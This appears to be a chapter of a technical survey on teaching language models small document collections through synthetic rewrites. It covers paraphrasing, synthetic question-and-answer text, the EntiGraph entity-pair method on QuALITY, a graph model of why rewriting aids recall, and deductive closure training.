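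Bigger generators did not write better training text. With the math prompt, Google's Gemma 3 gave the best result at 1 billion parameters (15.3) and a slightly worse one at 27 billion (14.8). Niklaus and colleagues attribute part of the difference between generators of similar size to "template collapse," in which a generator follows instructions so consistently that its outputs all look alike. In a sample of 1,000 math rewrites from Qwen 3, 115 opened with identical text. SmolLM2's output was much sloppier, with complete solutions for only 68% of its problems, but its most common opening appeared just three times, and its text trained better models.

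These results don't show how good a generator a small source corpus needs. A messy rewrite of one web page matters little among billions, but each error makes up a much larger share of what the target model learns when the corpus has only a few hundred documents.

Maini and colleagues used about 25,000 GPU-hours to generate 85 billion tokens, four times as many GPU-hours as it took to train one of their 1.3-billion-parameter models. Niklaus and colleagues later generated 486 billion tokens with SmolLM2 in about 14,700 GPU-hours, on newer hardware.

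A strong generator might also improve a target model simply by adding information that the original documents lack. Wang and Renda (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed this advantage by using a generator of the same size as the target model, pretrained on the same documents that it then rewrote. The target model still beat the best result from natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. The study again measured text prediction, so it shows that rewriting can help without outside knowledge, but not whether it improves recall of facts.

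### Teaching recent news

Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first tests on a small source corpus. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their models' training data ended. They had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from the articles and ten paraphrases of every passage. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the passages, with or without the paraphrases.

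| Model | Before training | After the original text | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases in all three models, and Ovadia and colleagues concluded that new knowledge has to be repeated in many ways. The study became a standard reference for that idea, but also for the opposite impression, that training on small corpora is unreliable. Abonizio and colleagues cite it for the finding that a naive approach brings marginal gains or makes a model worse.

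The results support both readings. Continued pretraining without paraphrases raised Orca 2's score by more than five points and Mistral's by two, which is close to the margin of error. It lowered Llama 2's score to below the 25% expected from guessing. In the same study, training without paraphrases on articles about school and college subjects had effects ranging from a six-point loss to a nine-point gain. Paraphrases helped all three models, but two gained 11 points and the third gained 4. All three did far better with a search system that put the relevant passages in the prompt.

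The rising curve also mixes the effect of variety with the effect of more training, because a model that trains on ten paraphrases of each passage processes far more text per pass than a model that trains on one. Accuracy doesn't seem to keep rising with every method. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which breaks documents into separate facts and then paraphrases each one, found that accuracy began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. This may be because a single fact has fewer useful rewordings than a whole passage.

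Abonizio and colleagues used more rewrites and a wider range of styles. They started with 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ended in 2022. They trained the model for two passes on the articles plus between 1 and 40 synthetic versions of each, then asked it 468 questions. The model wrote out its answers, and another language model graded them against the correct ones.

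Plain continued pretraining gave modest gains. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added paraphrases, up to the largest number they tried. Training on all four of Maini and colleagues' styles brought the model within a few points of its accuracy with the right article in its prompt. Without the question-and-answer style, the other three did about as well as simple paraphrases.

The extra accuracy from combining the four styles came from the questions and answers. Three prompts for different prose styles were no better than a single paraphrasing prompt, and questions and answers alone beat the three prose styles together. Abonizio and colleagues instead take the strong result for the four styles as a sign that several prompts are better than one.

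The researchers point out that GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the synthetic QA in these runs. The two sets did not overlap, but the same model working from the same article is likely to write questions about the same facts. When Llama 2 wrote its own training text instead, questions and answers lost their advantage over the prose styles. This may be because GPT-4o's training questions were similar to the test questions, or because Llama 2 writes worse questions. For simple paraphrases, it made no significant difference which of the two models wrote them, which helps anyone who can't send private documents to an outside company.

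To measure forgetting, Abonizio and colleagues tracked the model's average accuracy on seven unrelated tests of science and common sense. The average rose at first, perhaps because the scoring method compares the probabilities of the possible answers, which suits a model just trained on next-token prediction better than one tuned for chat. As the amount of synthetic text grew, the average tended to fall again. The exception was simple paraphrases, whose scores varied without a clear trend, though they also made up the smallest synthetic corpus. Adding questions and answers to the prose styles caused no more forgetting than the prose styles alone. The worst result came from a separate method that uses a specialized model to write instructions and responses, which taught the model only about as much of the news as plain continued pretraining did.

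### Why synthetic QA teaches quickly

Part of the explanation is in the loss. When a model trains on a question and answer, the part of the loss that covers the answer is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

and a closed-book test depends on that same probability. The question usually names the subject right before the answer, and it can supply the direction that the document leaves out, which avoids the reversal curse for that fact.

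Synthetic QA can also help a model answer questions about facts the QA doesn't cover. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, training on questions about half of the invented people helped the model answer questions about the other half, because it had learned to store or look up facts in a way that suits questions. This is useful for building a model that answers questions about a manual, but it makes it harder to measure how much of the manual the model has learned, because the score may rise even when the weights hold no new facts.

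In Niklaus and colleagues' study, rewriting web pages as tables with a question attached raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM. The questions came with the passage that contains the answer, so the target model didn't need to remember anything. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from skill at finding an answer in a text and giving it in the expected form. The same model got worse at continuing everyday descriptions. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a closer match to the test's format for better training data.

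Question and answer text seems to teach models more than the format of an answer. Maini and colleagues repeated some of their tests with worked examples in the prompt, which show any model what an answer should look like. If their synthetic question and answer text had taught only the format, the examples should have removed its advantage. On a set of hard school science questions, the model trained with this text still scored 36.4%, against 31.7% for the one trained on C4 alone. On MMLU it scored a point lower than the C4 model, again near chance. This is modest evidence because it comes from a single training run.

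With a small source corpus, a better control would be a second target model trained on synthetic QA about unrelated documents. It would learn the format without the facts, so the difference between the two models' test scores would be a fairer estimate of what the first one learned. Using different models to write the training questions and the test questions would also help.

A generated set of questions can also miss facts in the passage. Su and colleagues attach the questions to the passage, a simple safeguard that keeps any missed facts in the training text.

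### What a rewrite keeps

A faithful rewrite keeps the facts of a passage by design. It also keeps their emphasis. Suppose the source corpus states a fact $n$ times, the generator rewrites every piece $G$ times, and the fact survives each rewrite with probability $q$. The target model will then train on about

$$n\,(1 + Gq)$$

statements of it, counting the originals. If every fact survived equally well, a fact that the documents mention ten times as often as another would still be ten times as frequent after rewriting. More rewrites would raise all the counts and leave the proportions alone.

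In practice, $q$ is probably lower for details mentioned in passing, which the documents already state least often. Rewrites tend to be shorter than their originals, so they leave some details out. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their Wikipedia-style versions averaged 708, partly because the length of the versions was capped. A generator that leaves out the eleven weeks once may well do so again in the next ten versions. So rewriting can widen the gap between how often the main points and the minor details are stated. A prompt that asks for questions about minor details could counteract this.

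Rewriting also preserves which facts appear together. The generator works on one piece at a time, so two facts from the same paragraph repeatedly appear together, while two facts from different chapters never do. A document cut into $m$ pieces has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of pieces, or 190 if there are 20 pieces, and a generator given one piece at a time writes about none of those pairs. In the Skerrow pamphlet, Marsh's electrification and Tom Arkle's departure are in different chapters. Forty paraphrases of each chapter would give the target model many chances to learn both dates, but none would state that the last keeper left the year after the electrification.

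## Writing about pairs of entities: the EntiGraph method

The generator will write a text that connects Marsh with Arkle only if someone asks for one. EntiGraph, a method by Yang and colleagues, makes such requests systematically. It has the generator list the people, places, objects and ideas in a document and then write a separate text about each pair.

### The two prompts

In the first prompt, EntiGraph gives a language model the whole document and instructions to write a brief summary and list the document's entities as completely as possible. Entities here include abstract themes as well as names and objects. For "Defining Decay Down", a magazine article by David Plotz about American dentistry, the list includes dentists, checkups, fluoride and enamel.

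The second prompt contains the document again, along with two entities from the list. If $D$ is the document and $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the entities, the generator produces

$$\widetilde{D}_{ij} \sim \mathrm{LM}\big(\text{relation prompt}(D, E_i, E_j)\big),$$

where $\sim$ means that the text is a random sample of what the generator might write. The prompt asks for a retelling of the article that emphasizes the first entity, a retelling that emphasizes the second, and a discussion of how the two interact in the article. Each part has a heading with the article's title in it, which is useful because the test questions also give the title. A similar prompt for three entities asks for three retellings and one joint discussion.

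Yang and colleagues print part of the text generated for the pair "enamel" and "fluoride". According to this text, dentists point to visible flaws in enamel to sell cosmetic treatment, which they turned to because fluoride had left them with fewer cavities to fill. Similarly, a prompt with "Odile Marsh" and "Tom Arkle" would make the generator write about two chapters of the Skerrow pamphlet together.

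This depends on the whole document fitting in the prompt. The QuALITY articles average about 5,000 tokens, so they fit easily. A retelling of an article that long surely leaves out some details, but each retelling has a different emphasis, so a detail missing from the one about enamel may well appear in the one about fluoride.

### How the number of texts grows

A document with $n$ entities has

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{n}{3} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \text{ triplets}.$$

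A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs, 4,060 triplets, and more than a billion possible groups of any size. Yang and colleagues generated a text for every pair and for some of the triplets. With 100 entities there would be 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets, so long documents soon become expensive. Each request also includes the document, so the generator must process about two million input tokens to cover the 435 pairs of one 5,000-token article.

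Listing pairs also changes what the training text emphasizes. With 30 entities, each one appears in 29 pairs, whether the document mentions it once or on every page. Tom Arkle would get as many pair texts as the lighthouse, whereas paraphrasing would leave Arkle a minor character. Only things on the list benefit. The list would probably not include the eleven weeks that the electrical work took, so the target model would be trained on that detail only if a retelling happened to mention it.

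The method's name refers to a knowledge graph, which is usually a database of facts in the form of subject, relation and object, such as (Odile Marsh, electrified, Skerrow Light). EntiGraph is a graph only in a loose sense, because it treats every pair of entities in a document as connected and describes the connection in prose, without storing the type of relation or checking that one exists. If the pamphlet never links the storms to Tom Arkle, the generator still has to write about the two together. It will probably resort to interpretation. Consistent with this, about half of the sentences in a hand-checked sample of the synthetic corpus were subjective. Each document also has its own list of entities, so no generated text connects entities from different documents.

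In the original version of EntiGraph, Yang and colleagues also had the generator describe each entity individually, then write questions and answers about it. They dropped this step in the published version, and accuracy on QuALITY hardly changed, going from 56.42% with 600 million tokens to 56.22% with 455 million.

### The QuALITY experiment

The source corpus was the 265 QuALITY texts, which Yang and colleagues describe as mainly science fiction from Project Gutenberg and articles from the magazine *Slate*. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model line when the project began, expanded their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on the synthetic corpus for two passes, mixing in some general web text to limit forgetting.

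For the test, each prompt began with five worked examples about famous books such as *Moby-Dick*, and the model reasoned briefly before choosing an option. The trained models sometimes broke the answer format, so the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and discarded the ones they couldn't parse. They then picked one of the rest at random instead of taking the most common answer. As a result, the scores mostly leave out formatting failures.

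| Model | Training on the articles or text made from them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original articles, four passes | 38.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | EntiGraph text, two passes | 56.22% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 44.81% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |

EntiGraph raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, about 80% of the gain from giving the untrained model a search system over the articles. After the earlier correction for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing would have risen from 19% to about 42%. The small model also did better than GPT-4 without the articles, though GPT-4 had not been trained on them in this way.

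Accuracy also improved on the questions labeled hard in QuALITY, the half that hurried readers mostly got wrong. In the first version of the experiment, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 35.1% to 48.2% on these questions, compared with 42.1% for GPT-4, and from 43.9% to 64.8% on the easier ones. A model that had learned only the subject of each article would be unlikely to gain 13 points on the hard questions.

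To see how accuracy depends on the amount of synthetic text, the researchers drew random samples of different sizes from the corpus and trained a new copy of Llama 3 8B on each. Accuracy rose log-linearly, roughly as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of synthetic tokens in millions. A curve that Yang and colleagues fitted to the results runs from about 43% at one million tokens to 56% at 455 million, so $b$ is about five percentage points for each tenfold increase.

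Training on one million tokens of EntiGraph text, less than the articles contain, raised accuracy by more than three points, while training on the articles themselves lowered it. Because growth is log-linear, later gains take much more text. Going from 45 million tokens to 455 million added about five points, and if the trend continued, the next five would take about 4.5 billion tokens. Accuracy was still rising at 455 million, so the experiment didn't show where it would level off.

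### Why the original articles taught so little

For plain continued pretraining, the researchers used a separate set of QuALITY questions to choose the number of passes over the articles and the share of general text. Four passes worked best. The model processed only about 5 million tokens of article text, compared with about 910 million tokens of synthetic text in the main run, but the tuning suggests that more passes would not have closed the gap in accuracy.

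Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. The articles are much less varied than Llama's pretraining data, so training heavily on them may have damaged the model's general command of English. The articles also present each fact in too few ways, which makes the model prone to problems such as the reversal curse.

They didn't test either explanation. The drop from 39.49% to 38.15% is close to the margin of error, so there may have been little damage to explain. The more important result is that accuracy didn't rise, which a lack of variety explains better. That explanation also fits the biography experiments, in which a model could recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. The summaries described below also suggest that the model trained on the original articles lacked knowledge, because it wrote fluent English about the wrong plots.

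### The paraphrase baseline

To test whether simple rewriting would work as well, the researchers had GPT-4 repeatedly paraphrase each article in three of Maini and colleagues' four styles, omitting the question-and-answer style. They stopped at 38 million tokens, when accuracy was clearly lower than EntiGraph's at the same size and rising more slowly. They conclude that accuracy keeps rising only if the synthetic text is diverse, and that paraphrasing doesn't make it diverse enough.

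In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues made the stronger claim that accuracy from paraphrasing had plateaued. They stopped at 1.8 million tokens, with accuracy at 43.08%, because doubling the text from 0.9 million had made almost no difference. For the published version they extended the paraphrases to about twenty times as many tokens and described slow growth instead. The earlier score is close to EntiGraph's at 1.8 million tokens, which the fitted curve puts at about 44%. The comparison is rough, since the early paraphrases included a question-and-answer style and the test prompt had four examples rather than five. Still, it suggests that the two methods are about equally useful per token at first and that EntiGraph's advantage appears as the corpus grows.

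The paraphrase baseline may also have been weak. In the early experiment, four rewrites of every article totaled 0.9 million tokens, so the average rewrite was about a sixth as long as its article. The prompts required GPT-4 to keep all of the content, but at that length the results were closer to summaries. Splitting the articles into short pieces before paraphrasing them, as Maini and colleagues did, might have kept more of the details that the test covers.

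EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrasing doesn't seem to come from moving further from the articles' wording. Yang and colleagues found that four-token sequences copied from the articles made up 3.7% of the EntiGraph corpus and 3.0% of the paraphrases. For sixteen-token sequences, the share was close to zero in both, so both methods move well away from the original wording. The measure doesn't show how similar the synthetic texts are to one another, and repeated paraphrases of a whole article could easily resemble each other while sharing few phrases with the original.

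It is also hard to know which part of EntiGraph causes the gain. Most of the parts its prompt requests retell the article, each from the viewpoint of one entity, and only the last discusses the connection between the entities. The experiments didn't compare the full texts with the retellings alone, so the gain could come from connecting facts, from covering more details, or from both.

The paraphrased text came to only 38 million tokens, compared with 455 million for EntiGraph. Comparing results at those two sizes would be unfair, so the evidence against paraphrasing comes from the token counts that both curves cover. The results don't show how well paraphrasing would have done with twelve times as much text.

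### Synthetic QA learns faster, but costs more per token

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare EntiGraph with a stronger alternative. They repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to restate each article as questions and answers until they had 28 million tokens, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result as before. Accuracy rose much more steeply with the number of tokens than it did with EntiGraph. At 28 million tokens, it was similar to the accuracy from the full EntiGraph corpus, which is much larger.

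Their first reply is that continuing would have been too expensive. GPT-4 had to process a full article for each set of short questions, so most of the money went on input, and the 28 million tokens cost more than $5,000. They say that the EntiGraph dataset was much cheaper overall, and that their chart therefore understates its advantage.

This is plausible for the cost per token but doubtful for the total cost. The synthetic QA cost about $180 per million tokens. EntiGraph's corpus was 16 times as large, so its total would have been under $5,000 only if it cost less than about $11 per million tokens. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4 Turbo was then $30 per million tokens for output alone. For someone who only wants a given score on this test, synthetic QA may well have been cheaper, and it also takes much less training.

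Yang and colleagues' second reply is that they want a model that can use what it has learned in other tasks too, and EntiGraph texts, unlike synthetic QA, don't resemble the test questions. They cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned for question answering got worse on questions unlike their training data. This is a fair reason to prefer EntiGraph, but they didn't test the model trained on synthetic QA on any other task, so the comparison doesn't show that its knowledge is less general.

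### Summaries from memory

The researchers also tested EntiGraph on summarization. They fine-tuned the trained model on general conversations so that it would follow instructions, then asked it to summarize QuALITY articles given only the title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked each one against the article. It also judged whether the true claims were salient, meaning they contributed to the article's main message. The researchers then divided the counts of false and salient claims by the corresponding counts for human-written summaries.

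Each model wrote a short and a long summary of each article. The long summaries by the model trained on the original articles contained many more false claims than its short ones, but hardly any more salient claims. The EntiGraph model's long summaries contained more salient claims and only slightly more false ones, much like those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

"Cosmic Yo-Yo" is a story about two men who haul asteroids to Earth and compete with the Saylor brothers for a customer's order. In sample outputs, the EntiGraph model named the two men and their rivals and mentioned the yo-yo-like device they use to win. The model trained on the original articles described a young woman named Susan who travels through time. It also described "Beach Scene", another story, as a painting.

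The EntiGraph model's summaries also contain errors. One describes Purnie, the hero of "Beach Scene", as a young boy who must save himself and the animals from greedy explorers. In the human summary, Purnie is an animal who uses up his strength to save the explorers and dies. The model had learned Purnie's name, the setting and his power to stop time, but it got the ending wrong.

Yang and colleagues also compared EntiGraph with paraphrases on this task, using 29 million tokens of each. The EntiGraph model made clearly fewer false claims and about as many salient ones, though its advantage was generally smaller than in question answering. Training on the full corpus reduced false claims further. The 29-million-token comparison is useful because it holds the amount of text equal and doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4 both wrote the training text and judged all the results.

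The model could use some of its knowledge without being given a title. When the researchers asked how dentistry in the United States had changed, it mentioned the virtual reality glasses and massages that Plotz describes dentists offering. They also asked it to compare Plotz's style in the dentistry article with his style in a piece about the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic text discusses two articles together. The published model called his style in the first critical and investigative, and in the second more satirical. An earlier version began its answer by calling both analytical and critical. Unless such answers are checked against the articles, they are weak evidence that the model can combine what it learned from both.

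### Coursera lectures

The second source corpus, transcripts of Coursera courses in subjects such as data science, was less than a tenth the size of the QuALITY texts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87% after training on 32 million tokens of EntiGraph text. The trained model also did better than one trained on paraphrases.

The gain is only a third as large as on QuALITY, and the results are harder to interpret. Models trained on only a few million tokens often answered the test's less regular questions in a form that couldn't be parsed, so Yang and colleagues kept only models with at least 95% parseable answers. One paraphrase model qualified, which isn't enough to show a trend. The EntiGraph curve starts at a higher token count and covers at most a roughly threefold range. Many curves look straight over so short a range, so these results give little support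 to the claim that accuracy again grows log-linearly.

The paper presents this result as evidence that the method generalizes. In the doctoral thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, which restates the EntiGraph experiments without adding new ones, Yang (2026) says more cautiously that the method may extend beyond narrative text. In a conference talk, Yang and colleagues also showed a model trained on EntiGraph text from 1,000 research papers. The model gave a sensible short explanation of synthetic continued pretraining, but they reported no scores.

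QuALITY is the only corpus with a long scaling curve, and Llama 3 8B is the only target model. QuALITY's articles are short, self-contained and fairly easy to read, which suits a method that puts the whole document in every prompt. Manuals that each contain hundreds of entities, or whose important facts are spread over many files, would be a harder test. A larger target model might also benefit less from the synthetic text, since it may already learn more from the original.

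## A mathematical model of why rearranging facts helps

A faithful rewrite contains no fact that the source corpus lacks, so it seems odd that training on rewrites improves recall. Information theory makes the puzzle sharper. If the generator works only from the source corpus and adds nothing of its own, then

$$I(F; D_{\text{synth}}) \le I(F; D_{\text{source}}),$$

where $F$ stands for the facts and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that a text reveals about them. By this rule, the data processing inequality, the original documents are always at least as informative as anything written from them.

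In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that such results assume a learner with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, processing can create useful information. AlphaZero, for example, learned superhuman play from the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm, without human data. The paper proposes measuring epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A language model in training is also limited, because next-token training has no separate step for working out what two distant sentences jointly imply. A generator can work out the implication beforehand and write it down.

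This explains how rewriting can help. Yang and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of EntiGraph to study how much improvement to expect from rewriting.

### Facts as links in a graph

The model represents the source corpus as a graph of $V$ entities. For each ordered pair $(x, y)$, the corpus states a link from $x$ to $y$ with probability $p = \lambda/V$, independently of all other pairs. The constant $\lambda$, which must be greater than 1, is roughly the average number of links leaving an entity. A link from $x$ to $y$ doesn't imply a link from $y$ to $x$, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

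The learner is a table $M_t$ with a 1 for every link it knows after $t$ rounds of synthetic text and a 0 everywhere else. It memorizes every link it sees and infers nothing. The starting table, $M_0$, contains the links in the source corpus. Each round then has three steps:

1. The generator picks an ordered pair $(x, y)$, with all pairs equally likely.
2. It looks for the shortest path from $x$ to $y$ along the links in the source corpus.
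3. If it finds a path $x \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_k \to y$, it writes down a direct link from $x$ to each later entity on the path, and the learner memorizes these links. If there is no path, it writes nothing.

Accuracy is the expected share of all ordered pairs that the learner knows:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(M_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of 1s in } M_t \mid M_0\right]}{V(V-1)}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the generator's random picks, and $t$ plays the role of the number of synthetic tokens.

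### A case with four entities

Suppose the source corpus links A to B and B to C, and never links D to anything. A could be Odile Marsh, B the lighthouse and C Tom Arkle. Four entities make 12 ordered pairs, and the learner starts with two of them, so its accuracy is 2/12. The link from A to C (Marsh electrified the lighthouse that Arkle kept) is not one of the two, although it follows from them.

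The generator writes that link only when it picks the pair (A, C), which has a chance of 1/12 in each round. The probability that the learner knows it after $t$ rounds is therefore

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^t,$$

which is about half at $t = 8$ and 88% at $t = 24$. Accuracy approaches 3/12 and stops there. No path leads to or from D, or backwards from C to A, so more text can't teach the other nine links.

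If the corpus also links C to D, some links become easier to learn than others. The generator now writes the link from A to C both when it picks (A, C) and when it picks (A, D), because C is on the path from A to D. After eight rounds, the learner has a 77% chance of knowing the link from A to C, but still a 50% chance of knowing the link from A to D.

### The ceiling and the speed

In a large graph, the ceiling depends on how many pairs have a path between them. Yang and colleagues calculate this with a branching process, a model of a family tree in which each individual has a random number of children, $\lambda$ on average. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the family dies out, which is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

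$$\rho = e^{\lambda(\rho - 1)}.$$

A path from $x$ to $y$ usually requires that neither the links leading out of $x$ nor the links leading back from $y$ die out. Each set of links survives with probability $1 - \rho$, so the share of pairs with a path is about $C_\lambda = (1-\rho)^2$.

For $\lambda = 3$, $\rho$ is about 0.06 and $C_\lambda$ about 0.88. In a corpus with 100 entities, the documents would state about 300 of the 9,900 possible links, and rewriting could eventually teach about 8,750. The ceiling $C_\lambda$ falls quickly in sparser corpora, to about 0.34 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

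The paper's theorem puts accuracy between two exponential curves. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability approaching 1 as $V$ grows,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\left[p + C_\lambda\left(1 - C_{\text{LB}}^{\,t}\right)\right] \le \mathrm{Acc}(M_t) \le (1+\varepsilon)\left[p + C_\lambda\left(1 - C_{\text{UB}}^{\,t}\right)\right],$$

$$C_{\text{LB}} = 1 - \frac{1}{V(V-1)}, \qquad C_{\text{UB}} = 1 - \frac{(1+\varepsilon)\log V}{V(V-1)\log\lambda}.$$

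The lower bound holds because at least one pick, the pair itself, teaches any given reachable link. The upper bound holds because a typical shortest path has about $\log V / \log \lambda$ steps, so one round can't teach many more links than that. With 100 entities and $\lambda = 3$, the upper curve rises about four times as fast as the lower one.

The actual curve combines many exponentials, since some links are easier to learn than others. Yang and colleagues approximate it as

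$$\mathrm{Acc}(M_t) \sim p + C \sum_{k \ge 1} \mu(k)\,\bigl[\,1 - (1 - a_k)^t\,\bigr], \qquad a_k = \frac{k}{V(V-1)}.$$

Here $C$ is the share of pairs with a path between them, $k$ is the number of different picks that would teach a link, $a_k$ is the chance of teaching that link in one round, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of reachable links with that $k$. The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $V$ grows. In the random graph with $\lambda = 3$, the paper's more detailed formula puts about two thirds of the reachable entities at the far end of the search from any starting point. Only one pick teaches the link from the starting point to each of these entities, so these links take longest to learn.

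Accuracy therefore goes through three phases. It grows linearly at first, because almost every successful round adds something new. Growth then slows as the generator repeats easy links, and accuracy levels off when few reachable links remain. Yang and colleagues describe the middle phase as logarithmic, which matches the log-linear growth on QuALITY.

### How well the model explains the results

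To compare the formula with the QuALITY scores, Yang and colleagues kept three exponential terms and fitted

$$y(x) = 64.5 - 13.8 \times 0.9989^x - 8.5 \times 0.8961^x - 3.9 \times 0.0546^x,$$

where $x$ is millions of synthetic tokens and $y$ is accuracy in percent. The curve follows the data closely, but it has seven adjustable numbers, and many curves that rise ever more slowly would fit as well. The researchers didn't count the links in the articles and predict the curve from them, which would have been a much harder test.

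They also acknowledge that their proof would still work if the logarithm in the middle phase were replaced by any other well-behaved increasing function whose growth keeps slowing. They chose the logarithm partly because it matched the log-linear growth they had measured on QuALITY, so the model did not predict that growth.

The fitted ceiling of 64.5% is uncertain for a similar reason. The slowest term takes about 630 million tokens to shrink by half, more than the largest corpus contains, so the last eight percentage points are extrapolated. At 4.55 billion tokens, ten times the largest corpus, the fitted curve gives about 64.5% and a continued logarithmic trend gives about 61%. A run of that size could help show which fits better.

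The exponentials also depend on the generator picking pairs at random, with repeats. The real EntiGraph wrote one text for each pair, plus some triplets, and the smaller training sets were random samples of those texts. Without repeats, the probability that the link from A to C in the first example has been learned would be $t/12$, which rises in a straight line and reaches 1 after 12 rounds. The measured curve bends much more. Part of the bend may come from overlap between the texts, since each retells much of the article, but the graph model doesn't include this overlap.

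The learner unrealistically knows every link it has seen, so continued pretraining on the original documents should teach it everything they state, and paraphrases should add nothing. In experiments, however, Llama 3 8B learned almost nothing measurable from the original articles, and paraphrases did help. Tang and colleagues found that five synthetic samples per passage gave 58.2% accuracy on SQuAD and that 27 gave more, even though SQuAD's questions are mainly about facts stated in the passages. Much of the benefit of rewriting must therefore come from making stated facts easier to recall, which the mathematical model leaves out.

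The learner in the mathematical model also never infers a link on its own, though real language models sometimes do. For example, Lampinen and colleagues got some correct reversals by fine-tuning on a connected set of facts. A target model that already makes some of these inferences has less to gain from a generator that states them explicitly.

The model also simplifies the graph. In real knowledge graphs, a few entities have very many links, and *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), which studies how language models reason over artificial knowledge graphs, uses graphs with this property. The general formula allows for such graphs, but Yang and colleagues say it is then unclear how to calculate $\mu$. The graph model assumes that every path yields a valid new fact, but some paths don't support a conclusion. If Marsh knew the keeper and the keeper knew a sailor,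 it doesn't follow that Marsh knew the sailor.

### Training on the consequences of a fact

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows logically from them. In the graph model, rewriting gradually fills in the deductive closure of the source corpus. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had already based a training method on this idea. They begin by observing that a language model may fail to recall how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, yet can work it out if the prompt gives his birth and death years.

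The method starts with seed statements. The model writes statements that follow from each seed and others that contradict it, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. It chooses the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent, and is then trained on the statements labeled true. When the seeds come from a trusted document, the researchers fix them as true and discard whatever conflicts with them. Llama 2 7B both generated the statements and was trained on them, so the gains can't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

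The test closest to learning new documents uses MQuAKE, a set of invented changes to known facts, with questions about their consequences. For example, if a country gets a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is the prime minister's spouse?" also changes.

| Training text | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new facts alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Their implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
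| Implications that use related background facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds of implications | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

It clearly helps to spell out consequences, and this supports the central idea more directly than the fitted curve does. But most answers were still wrong, and accuracy was much lower with 1,000 facts than with 10. A learner that memorizes perfectly wouldn't have that problem. The better results also depend on facts that the generator recalled from its own training, so they go beyond what can be deduced from the new facts alone.

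The method also helped with reversals. After training on statements that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were smaller for people and their descriptions. Accuracy in the reverse order rose from 3.7% to 10.7% when training put the name first, and from 3.0% to 15.7% when it put the description first.

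Akyürek and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, this kind of training makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose the seeds related to a question are correct with probability at least $p^*$. The proof then requires that putting a correct seed in the prompt multiply the model's average chance of answering correctly by at least $1/p^*$. If 80% of the seeds are correct, the required factor is 1.25. A trusted document has $p^* = 1$, so it only has to help a little.

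### Wording and question format

The graph model treats a link as the same fact however the text phrases it. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analyze a case where only the phrasing varies and the learner has nothing to deduce. Their learner is a very small version of the neural network behind today's language models. It first trains on sentences that connect a subject to an answer through one of several interchangeable phrases, such as "was born in" or "hails from". It then trains on questions about some of the facts and is tested on questions about the others.

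Let $R$ be the number of phrases in use, $K$ the number of phrases in which each frequent fact appears, and $n$ the number of frequent facts in the training questions. If $n$ is large enough compared with $R$, the error rate on the other facts is at most

$$R \exp\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right).$$

The learner stores each fact through the phrases that expressed it, and the training questions connect the question format to those phrases. The questions therefore have to cover the phrases, but not every fact. With 20 phrases and 1,000 training questions, the formula gives a number above 1 for $K = 1$, so it guarantees nothing in that case. It gives about 13% for $K = 2$ and less than 0.1% for $K = 3$. When $nK$ is too small compared with $R$, the learner may store facts that it can't produce in answer to a question.

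This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied biographies of some people made facts about others easier to extract. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) similarly suggests that synthetic QA helps models use what they have stored. The formula also suggests that variety has limited value. The bound depends on $K/R$, the share of all phrases in which each frequent fact appears, so using the same set of forms for every fact may work better than inventing new wording for each one.

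Xu and Chen tested the theory by training GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, from scratch on films and their directors. Accuracy on facts outside the training questions rose with the number of phrasings and the number of questions. But the theoretical learner ignores word order, so the theory can't explain the reversal curse or the benefit of shuffling sentences.

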